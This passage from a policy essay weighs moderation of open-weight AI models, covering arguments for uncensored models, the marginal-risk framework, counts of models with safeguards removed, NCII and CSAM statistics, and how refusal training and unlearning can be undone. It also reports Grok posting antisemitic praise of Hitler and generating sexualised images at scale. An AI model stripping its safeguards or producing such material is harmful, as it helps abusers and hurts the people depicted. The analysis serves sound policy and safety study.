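So far, some of the most effective pressure on hosts has come from payment companies. Civitai cited them, along with new laws, when it banned models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic material as well as models of celebrities. A payment company can apply this pressure with little effort, but it knows even less about a picture's context than the developer does. Tensor.Art's restrictions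 also hurt people who made lawful pornography.

A ban on one site also doesn't stop users from posting the same models on another. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face stayed up for nearly five months, even though Hugging Face's rules already prohibited them and people had repeatedly asked for their removal.

### The user at home

None of these parties can supervise someone who already has a model and runs it alone. Advocates of moderation outside the model reply that offensive material usually has to spread before it does much harm, and that it spreads through content platforms. In their 2023 essay on social media, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that distributing disinformation is much harder than making it. They gave the example of a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly affected the stock market. The picture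 was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well. The Twitter account that posted it had a blue check, which made the account look like a news organisation's, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared the picture.

There is a good case for leaving the moderation of hateful text to hosts and deployers. Racist abuse doesn't reach its target if it never leaves its author's computer, and platforms can remove abuse that is posted. But some platforms, including 4chan, tolerate a great deal of it.

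The reply is much weaker for intimate images. Kapoor and Narayanan recognised in the same essay that deepfakes made without consent are harmful even if they don't scale, and that people had already used them for extortion. A blackmailer can send a fake nude to the woman in it and threaten to show it to her family. If she gives in, nobody ever posts the picture, so no platform has anything to remove. Services that block known images can weaken a threat of publication, but they cannot stop the blackmailer from emailing the picture to her employer. A pupil who shows classmates a fake picture on a phone does not need a platform either. Making CSAM is wrong whether or not anyone shares it.

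In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, before restricting what AI companies may release. They object that such restrictions burden the makers of tools instead of the people who misuse them. But they were writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defenders can repair software or screen orders for dangerous materials. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude has no comparable defence.

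In these private cases, the least-cost-avoider principle favours placing responsibility back on hosts and developers. The host could have declined to distribute an adapter made for one person's face, and the developer could have made the base model worse at generating sexual images.

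## The case for leaving models unmoderated

When someone uses a model at home to make a fake nude for blackmail, some people hold only the blackmailer responsible and would leave the model unmoderated. Most people in this debate ask what the developer or the host could have done to prevent it.

Two programmers have made this case publicly. Eric Hartford, who publishes versions of open models that do not refuse requests, defended them in a 2023 essay. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals from open models, explained his reasons to the American public radio network NPR in May 2026, in a report Michigan Public published as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Their arguments do not all support the same conclusion.

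### Three different claims

Someone who wants models left unmoderated may be making any of three claims:

1. Unmoderated models may exist, and people should be free to make, own and run them.
2. Developers should release models without built-in limits by default.
3. Hosts should carry these models without adding limits of their own.

The first claim requires little of anyone else, since a developer can still train its model to refuse and a host can still decline to store a copy that doesn't. The second and third claims need more support because they would require developers and hosts to give up precautions they may want to take.

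Hartford accepts that chat services for the general public should have limits. According to DailyAI's *Dolphin Mixtral* (2023), he thinks alignment in general isn't a bad idea, but sees good reasons to remove it from some models. Civil-liberties groups share some of his worries but are more cautious. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed eight leading models. It called safeguards "both natural and necessary" but complained that companies define them vaguely and explain them badly.

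### The tool and its user

Hartford tells people who download his models that they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with "a knife, a car, or a lighter". Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and says criminals use AI because criminals use tools.

In many cases, the user makes the decisive choices. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, said in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that the text a model produces depends heavily on the prompts. He found it very hard to see how an engineer upstream could be liable for it. Treating the model as a tool also prevents a company from blaming the model for its outputs. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its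 own actions, but a court made the airline pay.

Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, disagreed with Hall in the same article. She said developers have to take responsibility for a chatbot because they design it, build it and choose its training data. Blaming the user does not remove the developer's responsibility. A driver who speeds is to blame for the crash, but the manufacturer still has to fit working brakes. Hartford's own examples illustrate this, since drivers need licences and American law requires disposable lighters to be child-resistant.

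The comparison with a knife also depends on how much of the work the tool does. Someone who asks a model for a racist insult could have written it themselves, so the model adds little more than a pen would. Someone who uploads a classmate's photograph and gets back a realistic nude has contributed only the photograph and the intention. Without the model, they would have needed Photoshop skills or help from someone who had them, and most people would call that helper an accomplice. The comparison with a search engine fails here too, because a search engine finds pictures that already exist.

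An ordinary tool also does not encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some models without refusals responded to bomb plans with bubbly enthusiasm. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

Supporters reply that the law should punish misuse and leave the tool alone. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and then to defend it. In the rebuttal, GPT-4 wrote that a toaster, unlike AI, does not have far-reaching effects on society. In the defence, it wrote that people can misuse cars too, and that society sets rules for drivers instead of banning everyone from driving. Hartford saw some validity in both answers but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

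Punishment only works if someone discovers the offence. A person who receives a racist message has the evidence and can report it, but when someone makes abuse images of a child at home and never shares them, no one else may know.

### Control over one's own computer

Hartford's second argument is about property. *Uncensored AI Models*, a summary of his essay by the blogger algiegray, quotes him as writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023) quotes him telling The New York Times that the dispute "is about ownership and control".

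Many people who run models at home favour leaving them unmoderated, often for reasons that have nothing to do with offensive material. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments, dated March 2023 to January 2025, from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. One member's work had broken when a company changed its model without notice. Another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Members also found the safety filters of closed models paternalistic, and one compared a limited model to "a dull knife that can't cut". The study drew on the busiest threads of an enthusiasts' forum, so it is better evidence of why people hold these views than of how common the views are.

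The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. It suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people are free yeomen or "corporate serfs". It also acknowledges that open weights make gatekeeping impossible and let criminals use AI for crimes.

A related argument concerns privacy of thought. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* compares talking to a chatbot with writing in a notebook. Yang and Samuel, two students who wrote up a Harvard class on AI safety, place chatbots between Google Docs, where nobody expects moderation, and Facebook, where people do. They put chatbots in the middle because chats feel private but the service shares some responsibility for what it helps create. A model on someone's own computer is closer to Google Docs,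 since no company is involved in the conversation.

The ownership argument supports the first of the three claims well, but the second much less. A car's owner may be free to modify the engine but cannot demand that the manufacturer do it.

The argument from ownership also leaves out the people in the pictures. Owning a computer does not give someone rights over a neighbour's face. The notebook comparison works for a cruel story about the neighbour that nobody else will read, but it works less well for a realistic nude. Many people would feel wronged just to learn that such a picture existed, though its owner might say that it hurts nobody until someone shares it. They also could not rely on it staying private, because anyone with access to the file can copy it in seconds. Private ownership is no defence for CSAM.

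### Whose values?

Hartford also objects that the limits in ChatGPT reflect liberal Western beliefs that much of the world doesn't share. According to GPT-4's summary of his essay, he thinks every interest group should be able to have its own model, whatever its ideology.

People disagree about offensive material even when they are given the same rules. The Harvard class debated a real Facebook post that pictured and quoted the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. Facebook's rules prohibited praise of Nazis, but users argued that the post was a warning against false information. The students split almost evenly on whether to remove it.

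Models also differ in what they censor. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from different parts of the world in the six official UN languages and found that censorship varied with the model, the language and the political context. The paper calls for more ideological diversity among publicly available models. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about permissive ones (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king, citing the country's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board could not tell whether any company had intended this.

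Such results are a good reason not to rely on one company's model, but they don't justify having no limits. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes pluralism, which accepts that several conflicting values can be legitimate, from relativism, which denies that people can share any standards. A pluralist can oppose a universal rule on blasphemy and still want every model to refuse to make CSAM.

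Developers can also use pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as making models that can serve diverse preferences instead of a "Silicon Valley default". One version steers a model towards the values of a particular culture or user. This would address part of Hartford's complaint without removing every limit, although somebody still has to decide which values to offer.

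Removing refusals does not make a model neutral either, because the model has still learned from the same training text. Measuring the Machine points out that GPT-3's training text was heavily weighted towards English, which favoured the values of the people who wrote most of it.

Most of the disagreement Hartford describes is about lawful speech on subjects such as religion, politics and sex. Cultures differ over whether an adult may pose nude, which is a reason to doubt a worldwide ban on nudity, but this does not support making nude images of people without their consent. Free-speech advocates also treat some material separately. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, complains that governments now press AI companies to restrict much more than "clearly illegal content such as child sexual abuse material".

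His think tank also ranked the eight models by how well they and their makers protect free expression. Grok 4, a closed model, came first, and the open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek came last. The ranking mostly covered the models and policies as the companies supplied them, but anyone can retrain the two open models. An open model can therefore be more restrictive than a closed rival at release and still give its users more freedom once it is retrained. The ranking was also limited to text. A few months later, people were using Grok to make huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women, so a company that is permissive about political argument can still be careless about intimate images.

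### Fiction, research and a base to build on

Some legitimate work needs a model that doesn't refuse. Hartford gives the example of a novel with scenes of violence, sex or crime. Members of r/LocalLLaMA use such models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which they defend as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that models without limits can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter said police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

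Refusals may be a smaller obstacle than they were when Hartford wrote. The Future of Free Speech found in 2025 that outright refusals had become rare for the lawful but controversial prompts it tested. But those prompts were about subjects like reproductive rights and colonial history, so the result is weak evidence about requests for erotica or crime fiction.

Police and researchers could also get what they need without a public release, by identifying themselves and signing an agreement, much as Oakden-Rayner proposed for GPT-4chan. This suits novelists less well, because they have no institution to vouch for them and many would resent having to ask permission to write a murder scene.

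Hartford calls his broader proposal "composable alignment". The developer would supply a base model without limits, and each builder would add the limits that suit its product. The Oversight Board's report gives a reason to work in this order. A restriction in a base model can carry over into every product built on it, and the companies that make those products may find it hard to override.

The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) similarly divides the process into a base model, the assistant made from it and the finished product, and places filters mainly at the assistant stage. It warns that badly designed filters can become censorship, but also that neglecting moderation can help hate speech spread.

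Composability is Hartford's most direct argument for the second claim, that developers should release models without limits. It also fits well with the view that deployers should do most of the moderation. But it doesn't prevent a person who runs the base model at home from generating offensive outputs.

How much the developer's limits hinder a builder also depends on the type of limit. Refusals hinder a builder fairly little, because copies without them are easy to find. Michigan Public reports that the number of models on Hugging Face altered by one recent method has risen roughly tenfold since 2024. Filtering the training data can hinder a builder more, because the builder has to supply whatever the developer left out. Publishers of adult fiction therefore have a reasonable complaint against broad filtering of sexual material, though not against limits on CSAM.

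### Power in a few hands

Weidmann's main political worry is that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he says creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the present distribution of power will become permanent.

Others who favour open models share the worry but not his views on refusals. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing models and monitoring their use would concentrate power and could undo some of the Enlightenment's gains. Ben Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warned of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects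 to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the best models. He proposes a well-funded research commons and rejects "openness at all costs".

Publishing weights may spread power less than these writers hope. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost a sixth as much to run. It concludes that "openness alone does not distribute power", because access to computing power, data and expertise remains unequal. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes the same point about computing power, and adds that developers of open models can still build their own values into them.

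Weidmann's warning is also hard to reconcile with another common argument for leaving models alone. Members of r/LocalLLaMA say that regulation is pointless once weights are public, because bad actors will always find a way around it. If limits are that easy to remove, they cannot keep unrestricted models from ordinary people for long, and any that do hold also stop some bad actors. The warning makes more sense for companies that publish no weights, since outsiders then have nothing to modify. That supports releasing weights openly, which developers can do without leaving out refusals.

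The case for unmoderated models also depends on which abilities moderation would take from ordinary people. A model that refused to criticise governments would favour the people already in charge. But people do not need fake nude images of real women to hold the powerful to account, and an unrestricted image model gives power to harassers at the expense of the people they target.

A supporter of unmoderated models might answer that once companies can block child sexual abuse material, governments will press them to block other things. Mchangama's complaint suggests that this pressure is real, and FIRE, an American free-speech group, warns that engineers could have to reshape their models for every new political climate. This is a good reason to define limits narrowly and publish them. But if developers removed their limits on child sexual abuse material, governments would still have the same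 means of pressing them to censor criticism.

### Should hosts carry everything?

Forum members in Lee and colleagues' study feared that a black market would emerge if Hugging Face and similar sites removed models. One distinguished between trusting files from a well-known host and trusting "a random torrent". *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly warns that policies which only restrict access may reduce visibility more than they reduce risk. Weidmann is already working to keep his software available in case hosts remove the models people make with it.

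The fear that moderation will drive users to worse sites is most plausible if hosts ban whole classes of popular models. Novelists and security researchers would then have to look where files may contain malicious code and nobody handles complaints. But a host can remove an adapter made to produce nudes of one named woman and keep a general language model that writes horror stories. The novelist then has no reason to leave, and people who want the adapter have to search harder for it.

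Hosts can also use Hartford's argument about property. If his computer should do what he wants, the same goes for Hugging Face's servers, and the company may decline to store a model on them. To defend the third claim, supporters would have to explain why a host should have less control over its servers than a user has over a home computer.

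## How much open release adds to the spread of offensive outputs

Limits on open models can prevent only the harm that open models add. When Kilcher asked for an example of harm that nobody could have caused without GPT-4chan, he and his critics had no agreed method for looking for one. Less than two years later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method. Its 25 authors included staff of Hugging Face and EleutherAI, Arvind Narayanan, and Percy Liang, who had circulated the statement against GPT-4chan.

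### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk, the added harm that Kilcher had asked about, for deliberate misuse of open models. Their method adapts threat modelling, which computer security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, and they worked through them for faked intimate images:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. For NCII, these are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual images of celebrities or people they know.
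2. **Describe the risk without open models.** People had long faked nudes in Photoshop, and face-swapping software became popular in the 2010s. By 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social networks and services like Stop NCII can get images taken down. The older software was already too widespread to suppress.
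4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model on pictures of one person. Once somebody shares the result, people without any expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. The owner of a closed model can block such requests, but users of an open one can get around the block. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Many image models run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can realistically stop general models from spreading. A crackdown on models made specifically for NCII is feasible, as is one on the images themselves.
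6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms.

They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that good defences seemed hard to find. For software that searches for security flaws, they found that the added risk was low because defenders can use the same tools. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found that six had skipped steps or covered them only in part. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show an increase in risk by themselves. An earlier brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) likewise found the harms of open models better documented for NCII and CSAM than for other risks.

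The fourth step amounts to a subtraction. Suppose people make *N* offensive items with open models in a year, and would have made a share *s* of them anyway with some other tool. Open release then adds

*N*(1 − *s*)

items. If people make 10,000 fake nudes and would have made 7,000 of them without open models, release adds 3,000. The formula ignores quality, although some of the 7,000 would have been less convincing. Counts of models and images help to estimate *N*, but they give no information about *s*.

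The result also depends on what the analyst compares an open release with. Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing it with both older tools and a closed release of the same model, and they warn against assuming that the closed release would be safe. The framework doesn't compare risks with benefits, so it can't determine whether a developer should publish a model.

### Language models without refusals

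None of the seven studies was about hateful text. Researchers have since counted the open models that people have altered to stop refusing requests. The most recent count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September. Its staff searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and discard about 30% as irrelevant.

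The remainder included 3,471 original safety-removed models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Compression stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, but usually still good enough for everyday use. The people who make the copies are mostly not the ones who remove the safeguards. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one, while three accounts made 52% of the copies. These three convert models in bulk, and at least one takes requests from users.

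On average there are 2.4 copies of each original. Each copy contains everything needed to run the model, so if Hugging Face deletes the original, people can still use the copies under other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites. The number of copies per original is very uneven. One account published 192 originals, from which others made about 1,800 copies.

10a Labs concludes that removing original models does little to reduce supply. Judging from its data, acting against the largest copiers could reduce supply more. After the researchers collected their data, the second-largest copier disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, which had made up 11% of the copies. 10a Labs reports that these models persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

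The company also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that included or recommended a model with its safeguards removed. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%, and 92 applications were for sexual role-play or storytelling. People published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before a new tool made it much easier to remove safeguards, and it coincided with improvements in software for running models at home. Convenience seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

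10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous because people could use them for good or ill. The report does not give a count of how many of the 411 were built to produce hateful or sexual material.

These figures are rough because the AI classifier went through the material only once, and 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human judgements or measure its error rate. The search also missed private projects and several other sites, including Chinese ones. On GitHub, the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, which users give to projects they like. That is an average of seven each, so many of them probably have few users.

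A model labelled uncensored may still refuse requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified language models and five unmodified ones on prompts about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and harassment. The modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. Compliance among the modified models ranged from 35% to 96%, and larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Another AI model graded the answers, with some manual checks, and counted vague answers as compliance and gibberish as refusal.

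Removing safeguards appears to add less to biased text than to practical help with crime. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, rose from almost nothing to over 75%. It rose least for prompts that invited biased answers. Unmodified models already answered many of these prompts, and modified models answered them less often than other prompts. Sokhansanj suggests that developers struggle to separate fair discussion of differences between groups from harmful stereotypes, and that people who remove safeguards may care more about removing other refusals.

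Sokhansanj also compared modified open models with unmodified ones and did not test any closed service. The gap between 18.8% and 74.1% therefore reflects the effect of modification, not the marginal risk of publishing weights, because a determined person may be able to get a racist joke from a closed chatbot too.

Sokhansanj also collected download figures for 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that appeared to hold models with their safeguards removed. The repositories had about 43 million downloads by September 2025, roughly as many as one popular open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads. One person can download the same model many times, for example whenever they rent a new server, so the number of users is unknown but certainly smaller.

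### From models to readers

Both studies measure the supply of models, but neither counted hateful posts, and an unused model has no effect on readers. To measure that effect, researchers would have to sample posts on real platforms, work out which ones a model wrote, identify the model and estimate how many people saw them. Open models make it especially hard to detect generated posts and trace them to a model, because users can leave out any hidden mark that would identify the text.

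The six steps can still give a rough answer without such data. The likely abusers are people who want to harass someone or flood a forum. They could already write insults or copy them from 4chan, and moderators can remove an abusive post whoever wrote it. An open model mainly adds volume and variety. One person can send thousands of differently worded messages, which a filter for repeated text would miss. Kilcher's bots showed how easy this had become by 2022.

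For a single insult, *s* is close to 1 because the writer hardly needs a model. It could be lower for an automated campaign. A company that runs a closed model can notice an account requesting 10,000 insults and close it, but nobody can do that to someone running an open model at home. However, the platform where the messages appear can still block them, and older open models can already write them well enough. A new open release therefore probably adds little to the spread of hateful text, though this is a judgement based on how such text is produced and spread, not a measured result.

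### Sexual images and video

Realistic images are different because few people could make them without help. Two image models from 2022 show how much the way a model is released can matter. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed service. The company filtered sexual material from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the finished images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully to make non-consensual intimate images on a large scale.

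In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could remove. The training data included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The next month, a technique called DreamBooth made it possible to teach such a model a person's appearance from three to five photographs. Early abuse had focused on celebrities, but private individuals could now be targeted too. Others then built simple websites and apps on top of the open models. In September 2023, 34 providers of fake intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors, according to Graphika research cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

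People who use such an app do not download a model and may not know that the app runs on an open one. Much of the NCII that open release adds therefore comes through deployers, and a count of people who run models at home would miss it.

The comparison between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because Stability AI also took weaker precautions with its training data. Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, helps to separate the effects of openness and training data because it was also open but had filtered training data. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexually tagged models derived from the first version and only 186 derived from the second. The filter may have had less effect than this gap suggests, since the first version was still available and technical changes may also have put users off the second. Stability AI seems to have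 trained a later model, SDXL, on sexual material again, and it had 19,015 such derivatives.

Among open video models, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion dominated the same researchers' search results for sexual content. The researchers used search results because most of the more than 50 sites, apps and chat groups they explored offered no way to count anything, but a result can be a complaint or a question. On Civitai and an archive of its files, Tencent's HunyuanVideo accounted for 16% of the models for sexual content, second to Wan.

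They also compared each model's share of sexual content with its share of ordinary content. A ratio above 1 suggests that people use the model disproportionately for sexual material:

| Open video model | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and its archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
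| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues list all four as disproportionately used for sexual content. This is convincing for Wan, whose ratio is above 1 on every measure, but much less so for LTX-Video, whose ratio is close to zero on Reddit but among the highest for models on Civitai and the archive. Such swings suggest that search results can identify the most popular models but are too noisy to rank the rest.

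### Counts of child sexual abuse material

Charities that look for child sexual abuse material have found much more that is AI-generated in recent years. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports that the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, and that 65% of the 2025 videos were in Category A, the most severe.

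*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. This comparison may exaggerate the trend. The 2025 total for images and videos together was 8,029, up 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024. Almost all of those must have been still images, since the IWF found only 13 videos that year. If it counted the same way throughout, still images fell by about a third in 2025. Even so, 6,310 in six months is a faster rate than in 2024.

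Children are also reporting more fakes. Report Remove, a British service, helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports of suspected fakes to the service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The project notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

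American figures look far more dramatic, but most of the 2025 total came from one company. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from companies and the public, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained no information anyone could act on.

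Amazon's detection system flagged 1,098,047 items in data the company meant to train its models on. Amazon later found that 99.6% were false alarms and only 4,376 were CSAM. It also told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The 1.5 million figure is therefore badly wrong as a count of AI-generated abuse images.

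NCMEC divides most of the rest as follows:

| Type of report in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altered CSAM files with AI tools, without typing a prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Connected with generative AI, but too little information to tell how | More than 133,000 |
| Users tried to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Companies found CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
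| Users generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |

These categories are of little use for measuring the role of open models. NCMEC can learn of an attempt to generate an image only if someone sees it, and the company that runs a model is well placed to notice. An offender who runs an open model offline leaves nothing to report unless somebody finds the images. The American figures therefore probably overrepresent closed and hosted services. The IWF counts images that analysts find online, which can include images from open models, but its totals do not separate images by model. Its finding that offenders prefer open models is better evidence of the role of openness than any of the totals.

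The number of videos surged as open video models improved quickly, but closed models improved too. One year's increase cannot show how many of the 3,440 videos offenders would have made if nobody had released a video model's weights.

### Closed systems with weak controls

The best-documented mass production of sexualised images around the start of 2026 came from a closed model. Users of Grok's image-editing feature made 7,751 an hour at the peak, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. The New York Times's estimate implies an average of over 8,000 an hour. This peak and this average can't both be exact, but both are in the thousands.

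This would have been hard to predict from search results a few weeks earlier. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues had added Grok's image and video generator to their Reddit count because its owner deliberately allowed some sexual content. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the results on the forums for sexual material, but its share of ordinary results was higher. The ratio of the first share to the second was 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan 2.x. Grok's users did not need to install anything or find an adapter, and the chatbot posted its pictures on a social network.

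Closed systems have also spread hateful material. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its owner, xAI, deleted posts, apologised and blamed a change in the system that supplied the chatbot's instructions, which did not involve retraining the model on 4chan posts. In the same month, the American watchdog Media Matters reported that racist AI videos had drawn millions of views on TikTok. Many carried the watermark of Veo, Google's closed video generator. The views are evidence that the videos reached an audience, which counts of models with their safeguards removed do not provide.

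These cases show that publishing weights is not necessary for offensive outputs to spread widely. They do not show that it makes no difference. A comparison of four image systems helps to separate openness from weak precautions:

| System | Access | Precautions | Evidence of sexual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Closed | Filtered training data, checks on prompts and images, account suspensions | No known large-scale use for NCII |
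| Grok, around the start of 2026 | Closed | Inadequate for image editing | Up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | Filtered training data | 186 derived models with sexual tags on Civitai |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Open | A filter that users could switch off | 37,075 such models |

The last column mixes different measures, so the table can't show whether Grok or Stable Diffusion 1 did more harm. No one can count the images that people have made at home with Stable Diffusion and never posted, either. But within each pair, the system with weaker precautions had far more sexual use, so precautions matter whether or not the weights are open.

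Open release matters most after something has gone wrong. Grok's owner could disable image editing for everyone at once, but Stability AI could not take Stable Diffusion 1 away from the people who preferred it.

How much open release adds therefore depends on how companies run their closed models. As long as a popular chatbot will make a fake nude image of a stranger on request, many abusers don't need an open model, and *s* is high. If every closed service reliably blocked such requests, abusers would have to turn to open models or older tools, and a larger share of the remaining abuse would depend on open models.

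## Whether moderation inside an open model survives release

People refused by every closed service can still turn to an open model. How useful it is to them depends on which safeguards its developer built in before release and how hard those are to undo. Developers can use four kinds, listed here from the shallowest in the model to the deepest: attached filters, refusal training, unlearning and training-data filtering. The deeper ones are usually harder to undo, but the most encouraging results come from experiments on biology texts, which are a poor guide to how well safeguards would work against nude pictures and racist insults.

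### Filters and refusals

An attached filter scores each prompt or output and blocks those above a threshold. The developer can train one or use someone else's. This costs little, and the filter cannot damage the model's abilities because it doesn't change its weights.

Refusal training takes more work. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, along with examples of good refusals or people's judgements of which answer is better, and trains the model until it favours declining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as resource-intensive because they need so many human judgements.

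Anyone who runs an open model can easily remove both of these safeguards. A filter is a separate program, so they can leave it out. Refusal training does change the weights, but Maini and colleagues cite research suggesting that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal but keeps the knowledge it would have used to answer. Even retraining a model on harmless material for an unrelated purpose can weaken its refusals.

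### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to destroy a model's ability to produce unwanted material. Developers train an image model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model predict the noise. It produces better pictures as its predictions improve. To make it unlearn something, the developer trains it on examples of the unwanted material with the aim reversed, so that its predictions for that material get worse.

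Many models quickly relearn what was erased from them. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) took a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which an existing method had erased Van Gogh's style, and retrained it on 20 imitations of his paintings. The style returned within 100 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Another method, IMMA, prevented relearning but also damaged the model's ability to draw or learn harmless things.

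Their own method alternates between two kinds of training. One uses harmless pictures in the normal way, so that the model keeps its skills. The other uses the unwanted pictures and minimises

*L* = *L*<sub>max</sub> + *βL*<sub>noise</sub>.

Here *L*<sub>max</sub> is the negative of the model's usual error, so making it smaller makes the model worse at these pictures. *L*<sub>noise</sub> measures how much the model's internal activity differs from random noise when it processes them, and *β* sets the weight of this second term. The term is included because a model can draw something badly and still hold information about it in its inner layers, which would help it relearn.

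Abdalla and colleagues used the method against pornography, then retrained the protected model on pornographic pictures and inspected its output after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model still produced only noise or failed images, although it could learn a harmless subject. Each experiment needed a single graphics processor, which is very little computing power compared with what it takes to train an image model from scratch.

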